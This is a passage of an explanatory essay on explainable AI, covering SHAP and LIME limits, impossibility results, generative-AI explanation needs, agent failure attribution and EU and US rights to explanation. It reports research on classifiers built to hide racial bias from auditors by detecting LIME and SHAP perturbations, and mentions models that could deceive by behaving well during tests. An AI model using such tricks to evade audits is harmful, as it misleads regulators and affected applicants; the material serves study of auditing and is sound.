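Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, people chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradients multiplied by the input only 7.0% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published. In another third, people said that one explanation matched their intuition better, which makes it more plausible to them but isn't evidence that it is faithful. Krishna and colleagues state in their summary that 86%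 of responses showed people using arbitrary rules of thumb or not knowing what to do, but that figure comes from only 14 people who had met the problem in their own work. Seven of them had personal rules, five had no solution, and two used a measure of faithfulness.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because they can measure different things. Suppose that a credit score rises steadily with income and that an applicant earns exactly the average. The gradient for income is positive, because a higher income would raise her score. The SHAP value is zero, because her income does not move her score away from the average. This difference probably explains a pattern in the study's results for tabular data. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with gradients multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The first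 pair measures a slope, while the second multiplies a slope by a distance from a baseline.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. That would give users more consistent explanations, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. Sarpong and Commey instead want researchers to report the assumptions behind every attribution, such as the baseline and the method for filling in absent features. This seems better, because a data scientist who knows what each number measures can choose the one that fits the question.

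### How data scientists read explanations

Even data scientists can find it hard to tell what the numbers measure. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use two tools and surveyed another 197. One tool was the SHAP package, and the other produced generalised additive models, which are interpretable models that calculate a separate curve for each feature and add up the results. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and often misread their output, although their job includes finding problems in data and models.

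Replacing black boxes with interpretable models, as Rudin recommends, would therefore not by itself solve this problem. Krishna and colleagues also cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes.

However, LIME helped most of the students in the husky experiment notice the snow, and most of the practitioners whom Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed in *Position* said explanations had helped them, though the researchers warn that Kaur's participants were enthusiastic about tools they misunderstood. The snow was also unusually easy to interpret, because anyone could see that it had nothing to do with what makes an animal a wolf. A data scientist could much more easily misread a bar chart of 30 SHAP values.

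### Correlated features

Even a careful reader can be misled when two features carry the same information. Suppose that a bank's data include annual salary and monthly take-home pay, and that the two always rise and fall together. The bank could end up with any of three models that give every real applicant the same score. For an applicant whose pay raises her score by 0.30, the marginal SHAP values, which treat the features as independent, would be:

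| What the model uses | Salary | Take-home pay |
|---|---|---|
| salary only | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| take-home pay only | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| both equally | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Each row describes its model correctly. But the three models fit the data equally well, so random choices during training may decide which one the bank gets. If the bank retrains the model next month, the main reason for a decision could change from salary to take-home pay even though every score stays the same. Conditional SHAP values would be stable, at 0.15 for both columns in all three models, but they don't show which column the model uses.

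Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem. They consider rankings of features by overall importance, and show that when features are correlated, a ranking cannot meet all of these conditions:

- it matches the model;
- it stays the same when someone retrains the model;
- it decides which of any two features is more important.

The four-line proof assumes that training can produce one good model that relies more on the first feature and another that relies more on the second. No single ranking can match both. The three independent researchers checked their proofs with a computer, but this doesn't show how often the assumption holds in practice, so they also examined 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They give the example of a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio. Over 20 rounds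 of training, SHAP could rank each as the main factor about half the time.

Their solution is to train at least 25 models, average the SHAP values, and report a tie when two features cannot be separated. This is a good way to find which features matter in the data. It is less suitable for explaining a decision to a rejected applicant, because only one of those models scored her, and that model may have relied entirely on one of the tied features.

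### What an attribution reveals about a model's behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two conclusions people often draw from attributions do not follow, even without correlated features: that a positive attribution for income means more income would raise the score, and that a zero means income makes no difference.

Their result covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the average or baseline output, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

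A model with one feature shows the problem. Suppose the model uses only income, an applicant's score is 0.60, and the average score is 0.50. Completeness requires income to get an attribution of 0.10, whether earning slightly more would raise her score or lower it. The attribution compares her with other applicants, so it doesn't show how her score would change if her own income changed.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose that a user wants to know from the attributions whether a model's score rises or falls with income near a particular applicant. Whatever rule the user follows,

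specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

where specificity is the probability of answering "rises" when the score rises, and sensitivity is the probability of answering "falls" when it falls. Both refer to the worst case among all the models under consideration. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which also adds up to 1, so no rule is guaranteed to beat a coin.

The theorem assumes that the feature has a continuous range of values, that the baseline includes some cases well away from the applicant, and that the class of models is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes it elsewhere until the attribution reaches any desired number. For linear models, the usual methods give the right answer.

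To test whether the worst-case result applies to models that training actually produces, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used each method's explanations to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was especially sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, probably because they concentrate on the area around the input, but every method was near chance on images. The image results are less relevant to everyday use because the features were single pixels, and people usually look at whole regions.

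These findings undermine some real uses of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials that took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the survival results. A loan officer would make the same mistake by taking a SHAP value of zero to mean that the model ignored an applicant's debt.

Someone who wants to know how a model responds to a change can make the change and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes. If the output never changes by more than L for each unit of change in a feature, n random trials will detect an effect of size ε within a range δ with probability

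1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five runs are enough for a probability of 92%. The test never flags a feature that has no effect in that range. However, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and ten features need about 20,000 runs. This is feasible for a small credit model but takes a lot of computation for a large model. The user also has to decide in advance which change to test.

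### A biased model that looks fair

A dishonest developer can also exploit the way LIME and SHAP mask features. Both methods alter real cases, which often produces unrealistic ones, such as an applicant with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage. The developer can train a model to recognise these artificial inputs and treat them differently from real ones.

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) imagined a company that wants to sell a biased classifier to customers and get it past a regulator who has only black-box access. They built classifiers that decided purely by race or gender when the input looked real, but used a harmless feature when it looked like one of LIME's or SHAP's alterations. The explanations pointed to the harmless feature because both methods rely largely on altered inputs.

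The researchers tested this on data about defendants, American communities and German loan applicants. The table shows how often the harmless feature ranked first in the explanation. The last column shows how often the version made to fool SHAP gave the same answer as the original biased classifier.

| Dataset | Real basis of the decision | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Same answer as before (SHAP version) |
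|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | racial make-up | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The versions made to fool LIME gave the same answers as the original classifiers in every case. In one explanation from the COMPAS data, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0.0, and the 0.42 shifted to an irrelevant feature. SHAP was harder to fool. When the harmless rule combined two features, race was no longer the top-ranked feature in only 67% of the COMPAS cases, because SHAP must divide the whole difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, and tends to spread it over several of them. The versions made to fool SHAP also misclassified some real cases as altered ones, so on the communities data a quarter of their decisions no longer followed the biased rule.

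Changing LIME's settings did not stop the attack. Using both LIME and SHAP would give a regulator some protection, since the classifiers designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. Conditional SHAP values would make the altered inputs harder to recognise, but they can assign importance to race in a model that never uses it. Researchers are still looking for better defences, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes one against this attack.

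The regulator could have caught these classifiers more easily without explanations. The one for COMPAS labelled every African-American defendant high risk and everyone else low risk, so counting its decisions by race would have exposed it. A model that relied only slightly on race would be harder to catch this way, because a small gap between groups can have other causes.

### Debugging and certifying fairness

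Attributions remain useful for debugging because a developer can check what they suggest, for example by counting how often "Posting" appears in each class of the newsgroup messages. They can also help find leaked features, which reveal the answer during training but won't be available in real use, such as a code that a hospital enters only after making a diagnosis. If SHAP ranks this code first, the developer can remove it, retrain the model and see how far the accuracy falls, losing only a little time if it was a false alarm.

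But a model can still be flawed even if a developer finds nothing suspicious in its explanations. When Bilodeau and colleagues used SHAP and integrated gradients to identify which features a network was sensitive to, the results were close to random guessing. Explanations can also spread the importance of a leak across correlated columns, so that none of them stands out.

To certify a model as fair using attributions, an auditor has to infer from a low attribution for race that the model does not use race. But the attribution may be low because two effects cancelled out, because the developer built the model to hide its use of race, or because the model uses postcode as a substitute. Slack and colleagues conclude that existing methods are "not sufficient for ascertaining discriminatory behavior" in sensitive applications. An auditor should start by comparing the model's decisions about real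 people, and its error rates, across different groups. SHAP may then help to suggest where a gap comes from, but the auditor should keep investigating even if the value for race is low.

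## What did generative AI change about what people want explained?

Suppose the bank with the credit-scoring model also gives its staff a chatbot that uses its lending manual to answer questions. A loan officer types, "Can someone with two missed payments still get a mortgage?" A search program finds passages in the manual that seem relevant, and an LLM writes a reply based on the question and those passages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The officer may need an explanation of the reply as much as a rejected applicant needs an explanation of her score, but LIME and SHAP rely on assumptions that hold for the score but not for the reply.

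### A credit score and a chatbot's answer

The methods used to explain the credit model assume that each part of the input means the same thing every time, and this assumption fails for the chatbot. The credit model takes the same columns for every applicant, so an analyst can replace income with its average and compare the SHAP values for income across thousands of customers. The chatbot takes free text, which includes the officer's question, the passages from the manual, the bank's standing instructions and the earlier conversation. The word "missed" has no average value, and the next question may not contain it. Removing a word can also change the question, as when "Which applicants do not qualify?" loses its "not". Users of LIME already had this trouble with emails and newsgroup messages.

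SHAP also needs a number to divide. In the earlier loan example, it divided 0.30, the gap between the applicant's score and the average. A reply of 150 tokens has no such total. The LLM calculates a probability for each token, and a program could divide each of these among the parts of the input. But with 2,000 tokens of input, that makes 300,000 attributions, many of them for words like "the". The officer wants to know why the reply allows two missed payments, which the LLM could have worded in dozens of ways. Because the LLM draws its tokens from a probability distribution, it may also give her a different answer if she asks again. The older methods require a single output on a single scale, which stays the same as long as the input does.

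A credit model does one task, and the bank can check its predictions once it knows which borrowers repaid. The bank's lending policy treats missed payments as a bad sign, so an analyst who finds that they raise an applicant's score has reason to investigate. A chatbot's users can ask it almost anything, and they often ask because they don't know the answer. Its answers can be hard for even an expert to check. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) describe asking ChatGPT to summarise one of their own papers. It made up the authors' names, which they noticed at once. It also added a cultural dimension to their framework, which had only social and technical ones, and Ehsan almost missed the mistake. An attribution that traced the word "cultural" to part of the prompt would have been of little use to a reader who didn't know the word was wrong. With chatbots, it isn't safe to assume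 that people can recognise a bad output or a bad reason for it.

The bank's engineers can also inspect the credit model, retrain it and run it as often as they like. If the chatbot uses a model rented from a company such as OpenAI, they can only send text to a server and get text back. This rules out integrated gradients, which needs access to the model's internals. LIME and KernelSHAP can still work in principle, but the bank has to pay for thousands of queries to explain one reply. The older methods often assume that whoever owes the explanation controls the model. Courts that used COMPAS already lacked that control, and renting has put many more organisations in the same position. A bank can avoid the problem by running a model with published weights on its own servers.

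Retrieval also lets the bank record which passages the search program found. If a reply is wrong and the page on missed payments is not among them, the missing page is probably the reason, and the engineers can find this out without access to the LLM's weights. Ehsan and Riedl point out that, more generally, engineers who chain several components together can inspect what passes between them, even if they cannot see inside any of them.

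### What users ask

Two studies used similar categories to sort users' questions about AI, one for mostly predictive systems and the other for generative ones. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, most of whom worked on products that support analysis and decisions. They began with a bank of questions that existing XAI methods could answer, in nine categories such as "why", "why not" and "what if". The interviews produced 170 questions that users had asked or might ask, and 124 of them fitted these categories.

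Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, held nine workshops with 43 people at a large technology company, including 17 software engineers, nine data scientists and nine researchers. Participants imagined being Alex, an engineer whose team has just received an AI tool. They saw a programming task and real code from either TransCoder, which translates between programming languages, or GitHub Copilot, which writes code from comments and descriptions. They then wrote down what Alex would want to know, and Sun and colleagues sorted the questions into 11 categories.

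The table lists these categories in order of frequency, with what Liao's interviewees reported about similar questions.

| Question | Code-writing models (Sun) | Decision-support products (Liao) |
|---|---|---|
| What should I give it as input? | 1st, about 16% of questions | no such category |
| What can it produce? | 2nd | frequent |
| How does it work in general? | 3rd | important, especially to people with a technical background |
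| How well does it perform? | 4th | repeatedly ranked at the bottom |
| How do I change the input to get a better or different output? | 5th | ranked low; only three questions, including "what if" |
| Can I set preferences? | 6th | no such category |
| Why did it give this output? | 7th | often ranked at the top |
| What data did the developers train it on? | 8th | important when people first adopt a system |
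| What does it need to run, and where may I use it? | 9th | no such category |
| What are its limits? | 10th | came up under data and performance |
| What if the input were different? | 11th | see 5th |

The question that LIME and SHAP address, why the system gave this output, fell from near the top to seventh place. The way the researchers collected the questions probably explains part of the drop. Liao and colleagues found that people ask about data and output mostly when they start using a system, and ask "why" when it later does something unexpected. Alex was just starting, and each workshop looked at only one example of generated code. Engineers who had used Copilot for a year might have asked "why" much more often.

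The interest in input is more likely to reflect a real difference. Sun and colleagues note that the input to a decision-support system is often fixed, while a programmer chooses what to write for a code model and can revise it. Their participants asked whether to describe a whole problem in one sentence or break it into pieces, and whether to write small functions with clear names or long comments. But people wanted to give systems better input before generative AI. One of Liao's interviewees described doctors who wanted to know how a system extracted information from their notes so that they could write the notes differently. Another thought that explanations could teach chatbot users to phrase their questions better. People seem to want this help whenever they write the input themselves, and generative AI has led many more people to do so.

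A counterfactual explanation could meet this need by showing how a different request leads to better code. But older methods for finding counterfactuals look for the smallest change that turns a refusal into an approval, and no such boundary separates better code from worse. Sun's participants wanted code that was correct and fast, used little memory, and was easy to understand and test. One change to the request may improve some of these qualities and worsen others.

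Generative AI also gave people new reasons to ask where something came from. Liao's interviewees said that users asked about the source, size and gaps of the training data to judge whether a model would work for them. Sun's participants asked about the source too, but some also wanted to know about licences and whether they had the right to use the generated code. They wanted to know whether a colleague or the AI had written each piece of code in a shared project, and one workshop asked whether the tool was copying code from websites or generating it. A credit score doesn't raise these ownership questions, because a bank doesn't publish or sell the score as its own work.

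Users also asked how sure a system was before generative AI, but they had little use for the answer. Designers in Liao's study repeatedly dismissed confidence scores, and one called a figure of 67% a "stupid and hard to use metric". Sun's team showed participants code with a wavy underline beneath the lines the model was least certain about. Participants thought this would help them decide which lines to check, but they also wanted more, such as the alternatives the model had considered, the reason for the uncertainty and a way to run the doubtful lines separately. One way to produce such underlines is to combine the probabilities of the tokens in each line. This method can give a correct line a low score because there are several correct ways to write it, and it doesn't underline mistakes the model is confident about.

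Sun's workshops took place before ChatGPT was released. Programmers are also unusual users because they can run the code to see whether it works, whereas a patient who asks about a drug can't safely test the answer. The two studies share an author, Vera Liao, and drew on people in the technology industry. They are better evidence of the variety of questions people have than of how common each is among the public.

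One participant objected to how much users have to learn about phrasing a request, and asked how this differs from "just learning an actual language". Some people who ask for explanations may really want a tool that needs less explaining.

### Does explaining an LLM mean opening it?

Ehsan and Riedl argue that XAI researchers should stop treating "opening the black box" as their main goal. The companies behind the best-known LLMs do not let outsiders inspect the weights, and even with access, most people could do nothing with hundreds of billions of weights. They ask how learning what activates neuron 2142 would help a student who uses ChatGPT for homework. Ehsan and Riedl propose judging explanations by actionability, meaning what a person can do with them, such as change the input, contest a decision or learn when to avoid the system.

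Ehsan and Riedl describe three kinds of help that need no access to the model's internals. One is social transparency, which records who accepted or rejected the AI's earlier suggestions, when and why. In their fictional example, a salesman, Aziz, offers a client the price that an AI tool recommends. The tool displays the main factors behind the price, but the client finds it too high and leaves. Aziz might have offered a lower price if he had known that over 65% of his colleagues had rejected the tool's prices, or that a director had sold the product at a loss because of budget cuts during the pandemic. Ehsan and Riedl also cite a study of AI users in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare in which this kind of information helped people decide how far to trust a system.

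They also suggest testing an answer by asking smaller questions that the user can check more easily. The loan officer could ask the chatbot what the manual counts as a missed payment and which page sets the limit. If it gets these wrong, she has good reason to distrust its first reply, though correct answers wouldn't guarantee that the first reply was right.

The last proposal is to show users where a system's design does not fit the way they use it. Ehsan and Riedl compare this to a map of the places in a house where the Wi-Fi doesn't reach. For the bank's chatbot, this could be a notice that the manual is six months old and doesn't cover business loans. In a design study with 43 AI users, this approach helped people find a system's blind spots and anticipate harm.

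These proposals could help a user more than a heatmap would, but they stretch the meaning of "explanation". Ehsan and Riedl define an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The director's earlier sale may explain why Aziz's bid failed, but not why the tool recommended the price. If a fault in the tool affected every price, his colleagues' rejections would show that something was wrong, but the engineers would still have to find the fault.

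In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that understanding what happens inside generative AI models is urgent because many of their risks come from their opacity. Developers train an LLM without programming its behaviour line by line, so they cannot predict everything it will do. Testing its outward behaviour is a poor way to detect deception, because a deceptive model could behave well during the test. Amodei compares this to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. Developers also can only find a trick that gets past a model's safeguards by trying it, but understanding the model's internals might let them block such tricks systematically.

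Amodei wants the equivalent of an MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of faults in a model before its release. He thought researchers would probably achieve this within five to ten years, but worried that extremely capable AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. As evidence of progress, he describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of tools for examining the model's internals. This is encouraging, but unlike a developer checking a new model, the teams knew there was a fault to find.

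Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, which Amodei acknowledges. He writes that the company will try to use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries that highly value explanations, such as mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. His argument about deception doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives, though, and developers of competing models face the same problem.

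Much of the disagreement arises because different people need different explanations. Nadeem has to decide whether to use one answer in his homework, and a list of active neurons will not help him. A developer has to decide whether to release a model to millions of people, and cannot rely on other users' experience because there are none yet. Ehsan and Riedl do directly contradict Amodei in claiming that even if researchers opened an LLM, "we will not understand what we see". That claim is too strong, because Amodei describes how researchers traced some of the steps by which a model got from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. But he also admits that they had found only a small number of such pathways and expected there to be millions.

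### How much do companies want explanations?

Most figures on companies' demand for explanations come from firms that profit from that demand. *Building AI trust*, an article by the consultancy McKinsey, reports a 2024 survey in which 40% of respondents named explainability as a key risk in adopting generative AI, but only 17% said they were working to reduce it. The article recommends that companies hire specialists, buy tools and set up a "center of excellence" for XAI. The gap between 40% and 17% supports that advice, but it could also mean that many companies worry more about other things or don't know how to address explainability.

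The survey may not measure how much people want to know why a model produced an output. McKinsey describes the ultimate goal of XAI as high-quality outputs free of bias, inaccuracy and invented facts. A manager who fears that a chatbot will give customers false information could therefore name explainability as a risk without wanting to know why the chatbot wrote a particular sentence.

Gartner, a firm that advises companies on buying technology, forecast in March 2026 that investment in LLM observability would reach 50% of generative AI deployments by 2028, up from 15%. According to Express Computer, it attributed the growth to the importance of XAI. Observability tools monitor a system while people use it, recording its cost, speed, errors and invented facts. They can alert the bank that its chatbot's answers have become less accurate since Tuesday, but the engineers still have to find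 the cause. Even if the forecast comes true, much of the money will go on monitoring rather than explanation.

Gartner's definition of XAI, as Express Computer reports it, covers a model's strengths and weaknesses, its likely behavior and its possible biases. This is close to what DARPA asked for in 2016. Companies that use generative AI seem to want the information in DARPA's definition that a feature attribution for a single output never provided. They may struggle to get it, because most deployed explanation tools serve the engineers who build AI systems rather than the people who use them, according to research that Ehsan and Riedl cite.

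### Explaining what an agent did

The bank might go further and let an LLM process applications by itself. It would then have an agent, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes as a system that performs actions, observes their effects and adapts its behaviour to the feedback. The paper describes it as an LLM plus a harness, the ordinary program code that writes the LLM's prompts, runs the tools it calls for and keeps track of the task. When an agent does something strange, the cause may be in the LLM or the harness.

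Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, set out the difference formally. A predictive model computes y = f(x), and an explanation concerns one input x and one output y. An agent produces a trajectory,

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, sₙ)

where s is the agent's internal state at each step, a the action it takes and o what it observes as a result. Success or failure belongs to the whole sequence.

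Suppose the bank's agent copies an applicant's monthly income into the field for annual income at step 3. At step 9 it calculates from this figure that she cannot afford the loan, and at step 12 it emails her a refusal. An attribution for step 12 would point to the calculation, and one for step 9 would point to the income figure. Both would be faithful, but neither would reveal that the figure was wrong, so someone has to trace the error back to step 3.

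Researchers call this task failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. When several agents work together, a method can also get partial credit for naming the agent responsible. Naming the agent is easier but less useful, because if that agent took 40 of 100 steps, an engineer still has 40 steps to check.

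The earliest error can be hard to identify even in principle. In the loan example, the agent might have seen the applicant's tax return at step 6 and failed to notice that it didn't match the form. An engineer could reasonably blame either step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that such judgements are often ambiguous and may require expert knowledge. Some trajectories have hundreds of steps, so tracing them all by hand is too expensive.

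Developers can ask another LLM to find the mistake, but the results have been poor. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes a benchmark, Who&When, that tested three ways of doing this: judging the whole record at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly deciding which half contains the mistake. Halving takes only seven decisions for a run of 128 steps, but one wrong decision sends the search to the wrong half. Even leading models rarely found the right step. *A Mechanistic Study* also found that LLMs did badly when simply asked, and investigated whether they contain the relevant information without expressing it.

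A more promising approach gives the LLM specific constraints to check. AgentRx generates constraints that a correct run should satisfy, then tests each step against them. For the loan agent, one constraint could be that the annual income on the form must match the tax return, and step 3 would violate it. This only works if a person or an LLM thinks of the right constraint.

Chaduvula and colleagues compared rule-based checks of this kind with two older methods, SHAP and LIME. On an ordinary classification task, SHAP and LIME gave stable rankings of the features, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. For agents that handled airline bookings or searched the web, they could show which types of behaviour were associated with success across many runs, but could not reliably show what had gone wrong in a particular run. To find that, the researchers had an LLM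 judge check each run's record for broken rules, without telling it whether the run had succeeded. Errors in tracking the state of the task were 2.7 times as common in failed runs, and the researchers associate them with a 49% lower probability of success. Difficult tasks could cause both the tracking errors and the failures, so correcting the errors might not improve success by that much.

The record matters because an agent's own account may be wrong. Many agents write down their reasoning before they act, and Chaduvula and colleagues recommend comparing each stated intention with the action that followed and its result. An engineer can also replay the run with one step corrected to see whether the outcome changes. This requires keeping the random choices and the tools' responses the same, which is difficult if the tools are live websites, and nobody can replay a step that sent a customer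 real money.

People may also want an explanation when nothing has visibly failed. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a shop's agent about a late delivery and immediately gets a refund. The customer is happy, so a search for errors might find nothing, but the shop has lost money on an order that was still on its way. The agent gave the refund because its memory contained earlier refunds that had received high scores, and these outweighed the customer's actual question. The shop could try correcting the memory before changing the LLM.

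## What explanations does the law require, and can SHAP or LIME supply them?

American lenders have had to give rejected applicants specific reasons since the 1970s, about forty years before LIME. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, explained the purpose of this requirement in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). Applicants who know the reasons can correct a mistake or improve their credit record, and lenders who must give reasons are less likely to discriminate. These purposes don't depend on the technology, so a bank that buys a chatbot still needs explanations of its individual loan decisions.

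### The GDPR and the dispute about a right to explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only when a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene.

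Articles 13, 14 and 15 require companies to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. Articles 13 and 14 cover what a company must tell people when it obtains their data, and Article 15 covers what they can ask for later. The regulation mentions "an explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71, one of the introductory remarks that help judges interpret the law but do not create rights by themselves.

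Scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that Goodman and Flaxman thought it did, while Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that Articles 13 and 14 concern only a system's general logic. Some courts also took a narrow view. An Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the overall weights of the factors in its model, according to Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026). Such a global explanation can mislead the person who receives it. For example, income may carry half of the total weight across all customers, even though a poor credit history decided that person's case.

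### The refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely ended the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell CK how the assessment worked, but the company claimed that this was a trade secret.

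An Austrian federal court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in 2019. The company had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, although its actual assessment had led to the refusal. Vienna's city council declined to enforce the ruling, so CK went to the city's administrative court. An expert appointed by that court wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted it to list scores it had calculated in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

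The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required. On 27 February 2025, the judges held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism and its result. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" and show the customer which of her data went into the decision. She could not effectively contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

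The judges did not require the company to give CK its formula. They held that a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But a company cannot refuse to explain a decision because its system is complicated. The judges suggested telling CK how much different personal data would have changed the result, but left the Vienna court to decide whether this would be enough.

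If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access in these cases, and the judges found it incompatible with the GDPR.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that legal rights to explanation offer weak protection because they do not require explanations to be faithful to the model. The words "actually applied" now make that reason hard to maintain for the GDPR. The "equal weighting" that Dun & Bradstreet described would not meet the standard if the company had weighted the data differently. But CK cannot check this herself without the formula or other customers' scores. A company that gives plausible but unfaithful explanations may therefore get away with it unless somebody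 complains and an authority or court investigates.

### Newer European rules

The GDPR's right covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. The Court of Justice made this harder in its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA. As Górski explains, an agency's score can count as the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

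The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive goes further. Under Article 18(8), consumers can ask for a clear explanation of a credit assessment whenever it *involves* automated processing of personal data. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Consumers can also ask for human intervention and a review. These rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026).

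The EU's AI Act adds two provisions for high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring and recruitment. Article 13 requires developers to give organisations that use their systems what they need to interpret the output, but it gives rejected applicants nothing directly. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

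Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. Article 86 may matter more to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects after looking at an AI system's ranking. She has no equivalent of the credit directive, and the recruiter's involvement may put the decision outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

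An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay covers Article 13, but its effect on Article 86 is less certain because that right is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties.

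### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give the "principal reason(s)" when they refuse credit or make its terms worse. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender considered, so it is not enough to say that an applicant failed to reach the required score. But as the CFPB noted, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Age of automobile" can be an adequate reason even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

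The CFPB's 2022 circular applied these rules to complex algorithms and concluded that lenders may not use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote on methods like SHAP and LIME, the CFPB wrote that because post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which might be impossible for some models. In 2023 it added that lenders often could not rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials*, 2023).

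The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's page *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the legal duty remained. Lenders must still give specific reasons, but they no longer have the regulator's guidance on what this means for a black-box model. The United States has no general right to explanation outside credit, though a Colorado law will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027.

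### What an attribution tells a rejected applicant

Suppose the bank in the earlier loan example requires a score of at least 0.65. The applicant with a high income and a large loan scores 0.60, so the bank refuses her. Her SHAP values are 0.30 for income and 0.00 for debt, measured from the average score of 0.30. Neither feature counted against her, so these values contain no reason for the refusal. Regulation B does not allow the bank to tell her only that she missed the cut-off.

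The bank could compare her with successful applicants instead. If they score 0.80 on average, her SHAP values must add up to −0.20, so at least one of them will be negative. This comparison makes more sense for explaining a refusal. But the bank has to choose the comparison group, and its choice could change the main reason. An applicant who is told only "level of debt" cannot tell what the bank compared her with.

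SHAP also does not show her what different data would have changed the result, which is the information the Court of Justice suggested. In this model, the debt raises the score for someone with her income, so paying it off might even make her result worse, but the debt's SHAP value of zero does not show this. LIME comes closer because it describes the model's behaviour near her application, but its coefficients vary with its settings, as in the earlier example.

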